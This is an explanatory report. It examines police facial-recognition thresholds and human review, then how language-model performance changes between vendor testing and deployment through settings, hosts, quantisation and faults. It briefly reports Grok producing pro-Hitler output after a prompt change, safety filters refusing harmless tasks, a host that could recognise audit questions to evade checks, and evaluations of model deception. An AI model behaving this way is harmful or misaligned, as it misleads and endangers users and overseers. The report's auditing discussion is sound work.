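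The Metropolitan Police has since raised its threshold from 0.60 to 0.64. Based on these results, that lowers TPIR by 6 percentage points. If 20 people on the watchlist walked past in a day, the cameras would recognise about one fewer of them, and officers would deal with at least three fewer false alerts. Unlike the forces that searched the Police National Database, the Metropolitan Police had a test on its own kind of footage that measured both effects.

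NeoFace also has limits on how small, unclear or turned away a face may be before the software ignores it, and these affect accuracy too. When the testers relaxed some of these limits for the London video and kept the threshold at 0.60, overall TPIR rose from 85% to 89% and FPIR from 0.25% to 0.30%. Lowering the threshold to 0.58 instead raised TPIR by only 3 points and nearly doubled FPIR. The comparison is rough because the false positive counts are small (10, 12 and about 19 in 4,000 walks), but it suggests that an operator who wants more correct alerts should look at the face detection limits before lowering the threshold. In Cardiff, where heat had broken the cameras, the replacement camera recognised far fewer people until the testers adjusted the same kind of limits.

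The software lets a force choose a threshold below 0.60. National guidance from the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, suggests an FPIR below 1 in 1,000 in most deployments. With a watchlist of 10,000, NeoFace would meet that limit even at 0.56, with a rate of about 1 in 1,500. At that setting, a force could meet the limit on average but exceed it for Black women, for whom Mansfield estimated a rate of 1 in 920 on a watchlist with the demographic mix of London arrests.

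When Mansfield tested NeoFace, both forces used it without a threshold for still photographs, including pictures taken on officers' phones. For the phone pictures, the test returned the six best-scoring faces. The right person came first in every search in the test, but everyone searched for was in the gallery, and the photographers had retaken unsatisfactory pictures.

The phone results suggest that a threshold would have lost very few correct matches. At a threshold of 0.66, the system would still have returned the right person for all but 5 of 1,143 phone pictures. If the volunteers had not been in the gallery, the only false matches would have been between a pair of identical twins. In four of the five failures, reflections in the person's glasses hid part of the face, which an officer could correct by taking another picture. The photographs compared were taken within a day or two of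 each other, so the system would miss more people if the custody pictures were older.

### Two studies for Essex Police

Essex Police has used live facial recognition cameras since August 2024, with an algorithm from the company Corsight, and credits them with more than 120 arrests. It commissioned studies of the algorithm from the University of Cambridge and the National Physical Laboratory. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* gives the force's account of both. The Cambridge study, which arrived first, found that the system recognised Black men on the watchlist more often than any other group, a statistically significant difference. The force stopped its deployments while it investigated and waited for the second study.

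The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used the video and photographs from the NEC study. These are the results for a watchlist of 180,000, on Corsight's own scale of scores:

| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR | False alerts in the test | FPIR for Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 48 | 5.02% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 21 | 2.67% |
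| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 7 | 0.83% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 2 | 0.33% |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0.00% | 0 | 0.00% |

The two studies disagree less than they first appear to. At a threshold of 55, the laboratory also found the highest TPIR for Black men, 94.3%, and the lowest for White men, 86.5%. It judged that this gap could be due to chance. It also noted that more of the Black volunteers attended on the day the cameras worked best for everyone, which may explain part of the gap. If the gap is real, the cameras are more likely to identify a wanted Black man than a wanted White man, which is a different problem from stopping innocent people.

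Essex Police reports that neither study found evidence that the algorithm "disproportionately or excessively falsely identifies individuals". For the laboratory's study, this is true only at the higher thresholds. At thresholds of 50 and below, the laboratory found statistically significant differences in false alerts, with the highest rate among Black women.

Even at a threshold of 55, the evidence that groups are treated equally is weak. Only three volunteers had false alerts, and the rates for each group imply that one Black woman accounted for five of the seven alerts. The National Physical Laboratory acknowledges that so few alerts cannot reveal a difference between groups. A result that is "not statistically significant" may mean only that the test was too small to detect a difference.

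The laboratory's verdict on a threshold also depends on the length of the watchlist. The laboratory called a setting inequitable if the difference between groups was statistically significant and the worst-affected group's FPIR was above 1 in 1,000. At a threshold of 50, the expected FPIR for Black women is about 1 in 375 with a watchlist of 18,000 names, which fails the test, and about 1 in 3,700 with 1,800 names, which passes. A force can therefore make an acceptable threshold unacceptable by adding names to its watchlist.

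Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, helped Essex interpret the results. He advised against setting the threshold above 55, because the cameras would miss more dangerous offenders. Lowering it to 51 would raise identifications by 1.7 percentage points and false alerts by 0.23 points, which Taylor thought was not necessarily worthwhile.

The 1.7 points apply only to the few passers-by who are on the watchlist, and the 0.23 points to everyone else, so comparing the two figures directly makes the lower threshold look better than it is. Suppose that 30,000 people pass the cameras in a day and 20 of them are on the watchlist. Lowering the threshold to 51 would find about one more of those people every three days. It would also add about 69 false alerts a day with the test's watchlist of 180,000 names, about 7 with 18,000 names, and fewer than one with 1,800. The lower threshold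 would be much easier to defend with the smallest of these watchlists.

Essex chose 55 and said it was confident that this setting treats people equitably. It also committed to keep reviewing its alerts and their outcomes. Taylor's advice allowed the force to go below 50 only if it had an exceptional operational need to identify as many people as possible. With a watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory rated the algorithm as inequitable at every threshold it assessed below 50.

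## Does a human check make the threshold unimportant?

Police who use a low threshold usually defend it by saying that people review the results. In Britain, a trained user of the Police National Database compares the returned faces with the probe image, and an investigating officer then compares them again. According to the government's *Summary*, investigators must also "always seek additional corroborative lines of enquiry" before they act on a match.

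The best argument for this position is that a reviewer can remove a wrong face from a candidate list but cannot add a person the threshold excluded. A threshold that is too low then wastes only some working time, while one that is too high may leave a dangerous offender unidentified. A software error harms nobody until two people have agreed with it and found other evidence.

Reviewers cannot recover a missing face. The rest of the argument depends on how often they reject wrong faces and whether later enquiries catch the errors they let through.

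### Choosing from a candidate list

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists from an earlier version of Cognitec's DBScan, the product line that the Police National Database uses. Australia's passport office used the software to catch people applying for a second passport under another name. Each test list showed a real applicant's photograph above the eight faces that the software had picked as most similar from more than a million passport photographs. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that nobody matched.

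Students working without a time limit answered correctly on 45.1% of the lists for applicants in their forties and 39.0% of the lists for children. A second experiment gave everyone 18 seconds per list and compared untrained people with two groups of passport staff. One group reviewed candidate lists as part of its daily work, and the other was made up of facial examiners, specialists who analyse suspected fraud in detail and sometimes testify in court.

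In *Selecting police super-recognisers*, Dunn, Towler and colleagues (2023) later gave the same kind of test to police officers with an unusual natural ability to recognise faces. They screened 1,600 officers and staff in New South Wales with three standard tests. One selection rule required a very high average score, and a stricter one required a very high score on all three tests.

| Group | People tested | Lists answered correctly |
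|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Police super-recognisers, weaker rule | 38 | 65.4% |
| Police super-recognisers, stricter rule | 11 | 73.4% |

Answering "nobody matches" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the passport staff scored, but would never have caught a fraud. These staff checked about 60 lists a day. Their accuracy was unrelated to their years in the job, but individual passport officers, including examiners, scored from 20% to 85%. In a separate test, *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* found similar results for seven super-recognisers, who scored 76%.

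The examiners missed the applicant as often as everyone else did, but they picked fewer wrong people, which is the skill needed when the threshold is low.

These percentages do not transfer directly to police work. An investigator can take longer than 18 seconds, and the adults' photographs were on average almost ten years apart, which made them harder to match. But passport photographs are much clearer than most CCTV stills, and the Police National Database can return up to 50 faces instead of eight. People also make mistakes on simpler tasks. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports that passport officers accepted 14% of "fraudulent" photographs when comparing them with the person standing in front of them.

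### What review does to a low threshold

The table adds a human reviewer to the earlier example of 10,000 searches, of which 500 are for people in the gallery. With the National Physical Laboratory's error rates, a threshold of 0.80 returns the right person in 495 searches and only wrong people in 257. At 0.70 the figures are 499 and 3,097. The table applies three invented levels of reviewer skill to the lists these searches return. The first two roughly follow the overall scores of the passport staff and the examiners, with the assumption that reviewers err equally often whether or not the list includes the right person.

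| Right person picked when present | Wrong person picked when absent | Right leads at 0.80 | Wrong leads at 0.80 | Right leads at 0.70 | Wrong leads at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 248 | 129 | 250 | 1,549 |
| 70% | 30% | 347 | 77 | 349 | 929 |
| 70% | 1% | 347 | 3 | 349 | 31 |

In every row, lowering the threshold multiplies the number of wrong leads by about twelve. Better reviewers reduce wrong leads at both thresholds, but the ratio stays the same unless they find the additional wrong faces easier to reject than the others. They may, since those faces have lower scores. The experiment on passport staff cannot show whether they do, because its lists had no threshold.

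The additional work can also make reviewers less accurate. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites research in which people became considerably worse at noticing that two photographs showed different people as a long session went on, and when they were under time pressure. British police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to the police inspectorate's figures in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). That makes about 216,000 lists to review, or almost 600 a day. Super-recognisers could not easily take over this work, because only 15 of 1,600 people screened in New South Wales met the stricter rule.

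### Why large galleries produce convincing wrong faces

A search returns the strangers who look most like the person in the probe image. The closest stranger in a gallery of 1,000 people is a one-in-a-thousand resemblance, but in a gallery of several million it may be a one-in-several-million resemblance, which a reviewer will find much harder to reject. The software and the reviewer both judge how alike two faces look, so a face that misleads one is more likely to mislead the other.

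White and colleagues found signs of this. In an older experiment, people made errors about 30% of the time when searching line-ups of ten faces chosen by hand from a much smaller collection. The photographs in that experiment were taken only minutes apart, so ageing could explain why people did worse at finding passport applicants, but not why they so often picked somebody when the applicant was absent, because those lists contained no older photograph of the applicant. The researchers concluded that the software had found strangers who were easier to confuse with the applicant.

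White and colleagues also found that participants did better on non-white applicants (52.3% correct) than on white ones (48.1%), the opposite of what most face-matching studies find. They suggest one possible explanation: about three quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more white faces from which to choose look-alikes.

A higher threshold removes the wrong faces that only weakly resemble the person being sought and leaves the closest lookalikes. These are no easier to judge, so a police force that raises its threshold still needs skilled reviewers.

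### How scores and colleagues sway the viewer

A human check is most useful when the reviewer forms an independent opinion. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people to compare a perpetrator's face with three candidates that face recognition software had supposedly found. In one task, each candidate came with a confidence score; in the other, each came with biographical details, some of which suggested guilt. The researchers had assigned these at random, but participants rated the candidate with the high score, or with the incriminating details, as looking most like the perpetrator. They also most often misidentified the candidates with incriminating details as the perpetrator.

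Hiding the scores, as the sheriff's office in Oregon did, would remove one of these influences but also conceal how weak the candidates are. A police force could avoid both problems by applying a threshold first and then showing the remaining faces in random order, without scores.

The second visual check in Britain has a similar weakness, because the investigating officer receives a face that a trained user has already accepted. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* describes an experiment in which participants learned an invented super-recogniser's decision before making their own. Their answers and confidence moved towards that decision, whether it was right or wrong. People with better face recognition skills were just as susceptible.

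Suppose two reviewers each wrongly accept someone from 30% of the lists that contain only strangers. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same wrong person in at most 9% of cases. If the second reviewer always agreed with the first, the figure would still be 30%, and the second check would increase confidence without reducing errors.

### What the inspectors found

In December 2025 the Home Office said the police were confident in their training and manual checks, and had reissued the guidance to remind users of them. It also asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, to examine how the police were using the system.

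In November 2026, the inspectorate reported on police use of retrospective facial recognition (RFR), the search of stored images. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account, quotes the inspectorate's finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some acted on a possible match without making enough other enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a result that they took inappropriate action. Users had also searched with blurred images and images containing several faces.

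CaraComp adds that the police did not always record their searches. Without a record, a supervisor cannot tell which face a reviewer chose or why, and a person who becomes a suspect may never learn that software suggested them. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, found similar problems in its audits. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that forces followed data protection rules less well in retrospective searches than when using live cameras, and that staff training and record keeping needed urgent attention.

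The published accounts of the inspection do not give the share of searches in which a check failed, and "a small number of cases" may be a tiny part of the 291,341 searches. However, the defence of a low threshold requires reviewers and investigators to do these checks every time, and the inspectors found that some did not know they had to. Ben Russell, the National Police Chiefs' Council's lead on face recognition, said the police remained committed to using it responsibly and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its possibilities.

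### Two wrongful arrests

*Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, by Wilding and Booth, describes the case of Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer. Police arrested him at home in Southampton for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. A search of the Police National Database had matched him with CCTV footage of the burglar. Choudhury, who has a beard, said the man in the footage looked about 18 and had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no facial hair. He offered officers proof that he had been in meetings in Southampton on the date of the burglary, but they held him for almost ten hours.

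Thames Valley Police denied that the arrest was unlawful and said it was based on "the investigating officers' own visual assessment" after the face recognition match. If so, the officers carried out the human check and missed the mistake. Checking Choudhury's work calendar might have exposed it before the arrest. The force told Choudhury that bias in the software may have contributed, but an officer saw no need to raise the case as a lesson for the wider organisation.

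The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit shows how a human check can repeat a face recognition system's mistake. In October 2018 someone stole watches from a shop, and a face recognition search matched a poor still from the shop's camera with an old driving licence photograph of Williams. Police then showed a line-up of six photographs, including one of Williams, to a security contractor who had watched the footage but had not seen the theft itself. The contractor picked Williams. In January 2020 police arrested him in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours.

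The line-up was weak corroboration because it compared the same face with the same footage. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the thief, so a person who had watched the footage was likely to select him too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a force's leads are right, and that a witness picks the suspect in 80% of the right cases and 60% of the wrong ones. Only 57% of the suspects the witness picks are then guilty. If phone location data place 90% of the guilty suspects near the crime but only 2% of the innocent ones, 98% of the suspects placed there are guilty.

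Williams sued with the help of the ACLU, and Detroit settled in June 2024. The settlement bars Detroit police from arresting anyone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a line-up that directly follows one. Before police put a suspect found through a face recognition search into a line-up, they must have independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train its officers in the technology's risks and to audit every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

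The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States by March 2026, and calls such errors "as much human as machine". In one case from Tennessee, a grandmother spent nearly six months in jail. The count does not measure how often human checks fail, because it includes only cases in which somebody discovered that the police had used face recognition.

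### Checks that would make a low threshold tolerable

A low threshold is defensible when reviewers reject nearly all the wrong faces it adds and police need evidence other than appearance before they arrest anyone. It is most useful with poor photographs. In the earlier illustration with such photographs, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 found 35 more of the 500 people in the gallery and added 2,840 false returns. If reviewers picked the right person 70% of the time and a wrong person from only 1% of the other lists, the change would add about 25 right leads and 28 wrong ones. A force investigating a murder could reasonably accept that. If reviewers picked a wrong person from 30% of those lists, the change would add about 850 wrong leads.

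The experiments suggest how a force could improve its human review. It can select reviewers by testing how well they match faces, since experience alone does not seem to help. The first reviewer should see the faces without scores or case details, and the second should decide without knowing the first one's answer. Both need to be able to report that nobody matches without having to justify it.

A police force would still have to measure how well its reviewers do. White and colleagues suggest adding known matches to the lists that staff review in their normal work. This measures how often reviewers find the right person, but the force would also need lists that contain only strangers. It could film volunteers with ordinary shop cameras, search the national gallery with the stills, and remove any photographs of the volunteers from the results. Any face that a reviewer then accepted would be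 a wrong lead. Repeating the test at two thresholds would show whether lower-scoring faces are easier to reject.

The test can be small. If reviewers accepted nobody from 300 independent lists of strangers, the force could be reasonably sure that they pick a wrong person less than 1% of the time. British forces search the national database about 25,000 times a month, so 300 test lists would add little work, even if the police repeated the test for each demographic group. A force that hasn't measured this error rate has no data to justify relying on its reviewers to offset a lower threshold.

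## What changes in a language model between testing and use?

A police force can change little in a face recognition algorithm apart from its threshold and its face detection limits. A company that builds a product on a language model can change many more settings, and so can the *host*, the company whose servers run the model. Some vendors host their own models, as Anthropic does with Claude. The vendor of an *open-weight* model publishes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, so any host can run the model with its own software. Two services can therefore sell the same model under the same name but return answers of different quality.

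### Settings and their effects

The operator's standing instructions, called the system prompt, can be very long. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, links to a 950,000-character copy of the one for Claude Fable 5.2. But even a single short instruction can lower accuracy. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no harm in weeks of internal testing before release. After users complained, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of them showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

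Sampling settings control how the software picks each *token*, a word or part of a word. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random. The *temperature*, T, raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/T. If one token is four times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is 16 times as likely at 0.5 and only twice as likely at 2. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token. Another setting, *top-p*, keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of, for example, 95%.

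Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, traced a "significant portion" of the odd benchmark scores for its model Kimi K2 Thinking to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* doesn't report how many points these settings took off the scores. The company now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 on its own service when the model is reasoning. A wrong temperature can be hard to spot from outside the service. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a study of how to audit model services, compared eight answers at a time. It easily detected a temperature of 0 but did no better than chance at telling neighbouring temperatures apart.

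The *reasoning effort* setting controls how much a model writes out before it answers. In August 2025, a software fault gave a rough measure of its effect. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on questions from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. It repeated the test 32 times with each host, always requesting high effort. Six hosts scored 93.3%, but Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0%. Willison (2025) reported in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* that a Microsoft employee had confirmed the cause: Azure's old software ignored the effort setting and ran every request at medium. After an update, Azure also scored 93.3%. The update may have changed other things, so effort may not account for all 13 points.

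Most users keep the default effort level. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default in Claude Code from high to medium because some requests took so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent, yet most stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change. The company restored the high default a month later.

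The *context window* is the amount of text a model can consider at once, including the conversation so far and the model's own reasoning. A host can offer a shorter window than the model supports, or cap the length of each answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the effect of such caps on the open-weight model GLM-5.2, using 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. Some hosts cut the model off before it had finished reasoning. On the hosts with the tightest caps, the model scored at most half as high as a copy that Artificial Analysis ran itself.

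Tools let a model search the web or run a program, for example. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Fable 5 scored 56.8% without tools and 64.5% with them, according to Anthropic's results as reproduced by the coding blog CodingFleet. An operator that switches off web search to protect its data should plan around the lower figure.

When an operator trains a model further, the weights change and the model's safe behaviour can weaken, so the vendor's safety results may not hold for the new version.

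### The same weights on different hosts

Artificial Analysis has kept testing gpt-oss-120b. Its newer measure, the Endpoint Accuracy Index, compares each host with a *reference*, a copy of the official weights that Artificial Analysis runs on its own servers as the vendor recommends. The index gives equal weight to tests of tool use, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents. A host that matches the reference scores 100%. The last column of the table gives results from late 2026, from *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*.

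| Host | AIME score, first results, August 2025 | AIME score, 20 August 2025 | Accuracy relative to the reference, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | 93.3% | 93.3% | 98% |
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92% |
| Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% | 81% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% | 104% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97% |
| Google Vertex | not tested | 83.3% | 78% |

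Ten of the 15 hosts in the late 2026 results were within four points of the reference, so most ran the model about as well as Artificial Analysis did. The other five lost 7% to 22% of the model's accuracy. A host's 2025 score was a poor guide to its 2026 score. Amazon rose from one of the lowest scores to the highest, while Together AI fell from a high score to a low one. Differences between the two tests may explain part of the change.

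Price did not predict answer quality any better. CoreWeave, the cheapest host at about seven cents per task, matched the reference, while Together AI charged 35 cents. But in separate measurements, CoreWeave failed to answer 11.9% of requests, and DeepInfra, the next cheapest, 31.6%. An operator would notice those failures at once, but might take months to notice that a host's answers were slightly worse.

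Artificial Analysis links the low scores to ordinary engineering choices. Some hosts score 22% on the tool-use test, compared with 37% for the reference, because they format or interpret the model's tool requests differently. Some produce far less reasoning at the same effort setting. The differences also depend on the model, since most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model, matched the reference.

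Moonshot AI checks the hosts of its Kimi models in a similar way. When a model uses a tool, it writes a structured request that names the tool and supplies the details, such as a search term. If the structure is wrong, the operator's program cannot carry out the request. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 prompts to each host and counts how many of the resulting tool requests are valid. It also checks whether the host's copy asks for a tool on the same prompts as Moonshot's own service does. For this it uses the F1 score, which combines two shares:

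F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the host's tool requests that came on prompts where the official service also made one. Recall is the share of the official service's tool requests that the host's copy made too. These are some of the results for the model Kimi K2 0905 in November 2025:

| Host or software | Tool requests | Valid | Share valid | Agreement with official service (F1) |
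|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (official) | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% | about 84% with itself |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 1,365 | 100% | at least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76% | at least 80% |
| Together AI | 1,266 | 911 | 72% | at least 80% |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84% | 50.6% |

Repeated runs of the official service match only about 84% of the time because sampling is random, so Moonshot accepts any match rate above 80%. Groq's copy wrote perfect tool requests but often made them on the wrong prompts. Together AI's copy chose the right prompts, but more than a quarter of its requests were unusable. Good results on one model did not carry over to another. On the same day, only 87% of DeepInfra's tool requests were valid with Kimi K2 Thinking.

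The row for vLLM, free software that many hosts use to run models, was once much worse. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's first attempt to run Kimi K2 on it, which produced only 218 valid tool requests. The engineer found three faults:

- The software left out the marker that tells the model its turn to answer has begun, so the model often carried on the conversation as plain text.
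- When an earlier message was empty, the software inserted a stray piece of code into the prompt.
- The software threw away usable tool requests if their labels differed slightly from the expected format.

After Moonshot corrected the template that turns a conversation into a prompt, the number of valid requests rose to 1,007. Some of the remaining errors were requests for tools not listed in the prompt. Moonshot's service prevents these errors by restricting which tokens the model can choose, and it also tidies the labels in old messages. Neither safeguard comes with the published weights. A score from the official service therefore measures the weights together with the surrounding software, and a host that downloads the weights gets only part of what Moonshot tested.

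### Does lower precision make a model worse?

Hosts can save money by storing each weight less precisely, which is called *quantisation*. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the smaller version needs fewer chips and usually runs faster.

Careful quantisation seems to reduce a model's performance only slightly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) compared quantised models with the originals on four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and science. The scores were generally close, and the differences were hard to distinguish from random variation between runs. Some vendors now design their models for low precision. Kimi K2 Thinking uses 4-bit weights from the start, and NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* describes the savings in time and memory as "lossless".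 That description is promotional, but a host running this model at 4 bits is following the vendor's design.

The evidence is weaker for long tasks. Small token errors matter little in a short answer but have more chances to build up over a long chain of reasoning. Moonshot includes the AIME questions in its newer host tests partly because their long answers expose quantisation damage that short benchmarks miss. More drastic compression can also do obvious harm. In the first AIME results for gpt-oss-120b, CompactifAI, which sells highly compressed models that it says keep their original accuracy, scored 36.7%, against 93.3% for the best hosts. Willison thinks the compression helps explain the score.

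An operator therefore can't learn much from the number of bits used in quantisation. The software faults in Kimi K2's tool requests did far more damage than quantisation did on the four benchmarks. An operator would learn more by running a long task of its own on both the host's copy and the official service.

### When the host sells a different model

Some resellers may not be running the model they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs". These are unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the vendor does not sell them. The researchers found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested three in depth.

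On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's official service and about 37% through the three resellers. The researchers also used *fingerprinting*, in which they sent a model specially written questions and compared its answers with those of known models. Of the resellers' 24 model endpoints, 11 failed the identity check, and three more differed substantially from the official model.

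Zhang and colleagues caution that a low score may come from an unstable service, and that a fingerprint match is evidence, but not proof, that a reseller swapped the model. They also don't extend their results to the 14 services they didn't test. But 116 of the 187 papers had passed peer review, so some published results about a named model may describe a different one without the testers knowing.

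Substitution is harder to catch when the replacement is a quantised copy of the same model, or when the host swaps only some answers. Suppose that a host swaps a share ε of its answers and that each swapped answer gives itself away with probability q. The chance that m test questions all fail to reveal the swap is about e^(−εqm). To keep that chance down to δ, an auditor needs

m = ln(1/δ) ÷ (ε × q)

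questions, a formula that *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* uses for its audits. With invented values of 0.2 for q and 0.05 for δ, the auditor needs about 15 questions if the host swaps every answer and about 150 if it swaps one in ten. The study could detect a change from 16 to 4 bits when it chose the right test questions, but how easily depended on the model.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest host could try to avoid detection by recognising unusual test questions and sending only those to the genuine model. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a host that keeps its temperature secret can also blame a low score on the temperature.

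### Changes after release

A model's answers can also get worse in use even if nobody has replaced the model. In August and September 2025, three server faults degraded Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that one fault sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change to how the company distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour.

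Some users were affected more than the averages suggest. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's next requests were likely to go there too, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. The misrouting rate also depended on where customers bought the model. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

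Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third arose because parts of the system calculated token probabilities at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit. The two calculations sometimes gave different results for which token was most likely, and the system then dropped that token. When engineers fixed this, they exposed an error in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results.

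Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems customers use.

Several kinds of tests at Anthropic missed another fault in March 2026, as did human and automated code review. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can take account of why it made each change to a program. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour's break, but a bug deleted it again at every later turn. The tool became forgetful and repeated itself, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. The bug did not affect the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model, so a benchmark run through the API in those weeks would not have detected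 it.

xAI's chatbot Grok shows how far a prompt can change behaviour. On 7 July 2025 an update added old instructions to the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours. xAI then tested the instructions to find the ones responsible, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The culprits told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. As an outside expert told Fortune (2025), changing a system prompt can alter a model's behaviour quickly without a full update.

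xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying model. The timing and the company's experiments make it likely that the prompt triggered the outburst, but it may not explain all of Grok's political behaviour. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* was sceptical of the excuse. It noted that the newest version of Grok searched for Musk's own posts when asked about contested topics, which xAI said it would correct in the model itself. In either case, a safety test that finished on 6 July would not have covered the prompt that went live a day later.

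### The settings behind a published score

Vendors often state the setting they used to get a score. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Fable 5.2 a score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index at high effort. The index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. OpenAI's main results for gpt-oss also come from the high setting, according to its report on the model.

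Operators often use a cheaper setup than the one tested. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic recommends a smaller model, Opus 5.5, at medium effort for most tasks. An operator who follows this advice uses a different model and effort level from those that produced the 41.3%.

A higher effort setting does not always give a better result. Anthropic first reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 that the model did best at maximum effort on Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a business, but two days later corrected this to high effort, a lower setting. The headline results for Claude Opus 5 came from several effort levels, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Choosing the best level for each benchmark shows what the model can do, but an operator who uses one level for a whole product should expect lower scores on some of them.

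### With safeguards or without them

Safeguards also change a model's scores. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, could answer instead of Fable. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. In tests by Artificial Analysis, it happened on about 8% of tasks, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. A company using Fable 5 through the API got a refusal unless it had turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8.

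Fable 5's ranking depended on how testers counted flagged requests. It was at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered them, but dropped significantly when testers scored refusals as failures. The second ranking is the relevant one for an operator that leaves the fallback to Opus 4.8 off.

The filters also catch harmless work, and how much depends on the cut-offs the vendor sets. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that were triggered by tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

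Safety results come from various versions of a model, so an operator needs to know which one each result describes:

| Safety result | What Anthropic tested |
|---|---|
| How Opus 5.5 behaves as an agent | The model without the extra safeguards that customers get |
| How well Opus 5.5 can run a covert influence campaign | A variant with reduced safety training |
| How well Opus 5.5 resists attempts to get round its cybersecurity limits | The safeguards themselves |
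| How often Fable 5 deceives people or helps with misuse | Mythos 5, which has looser safeguards |

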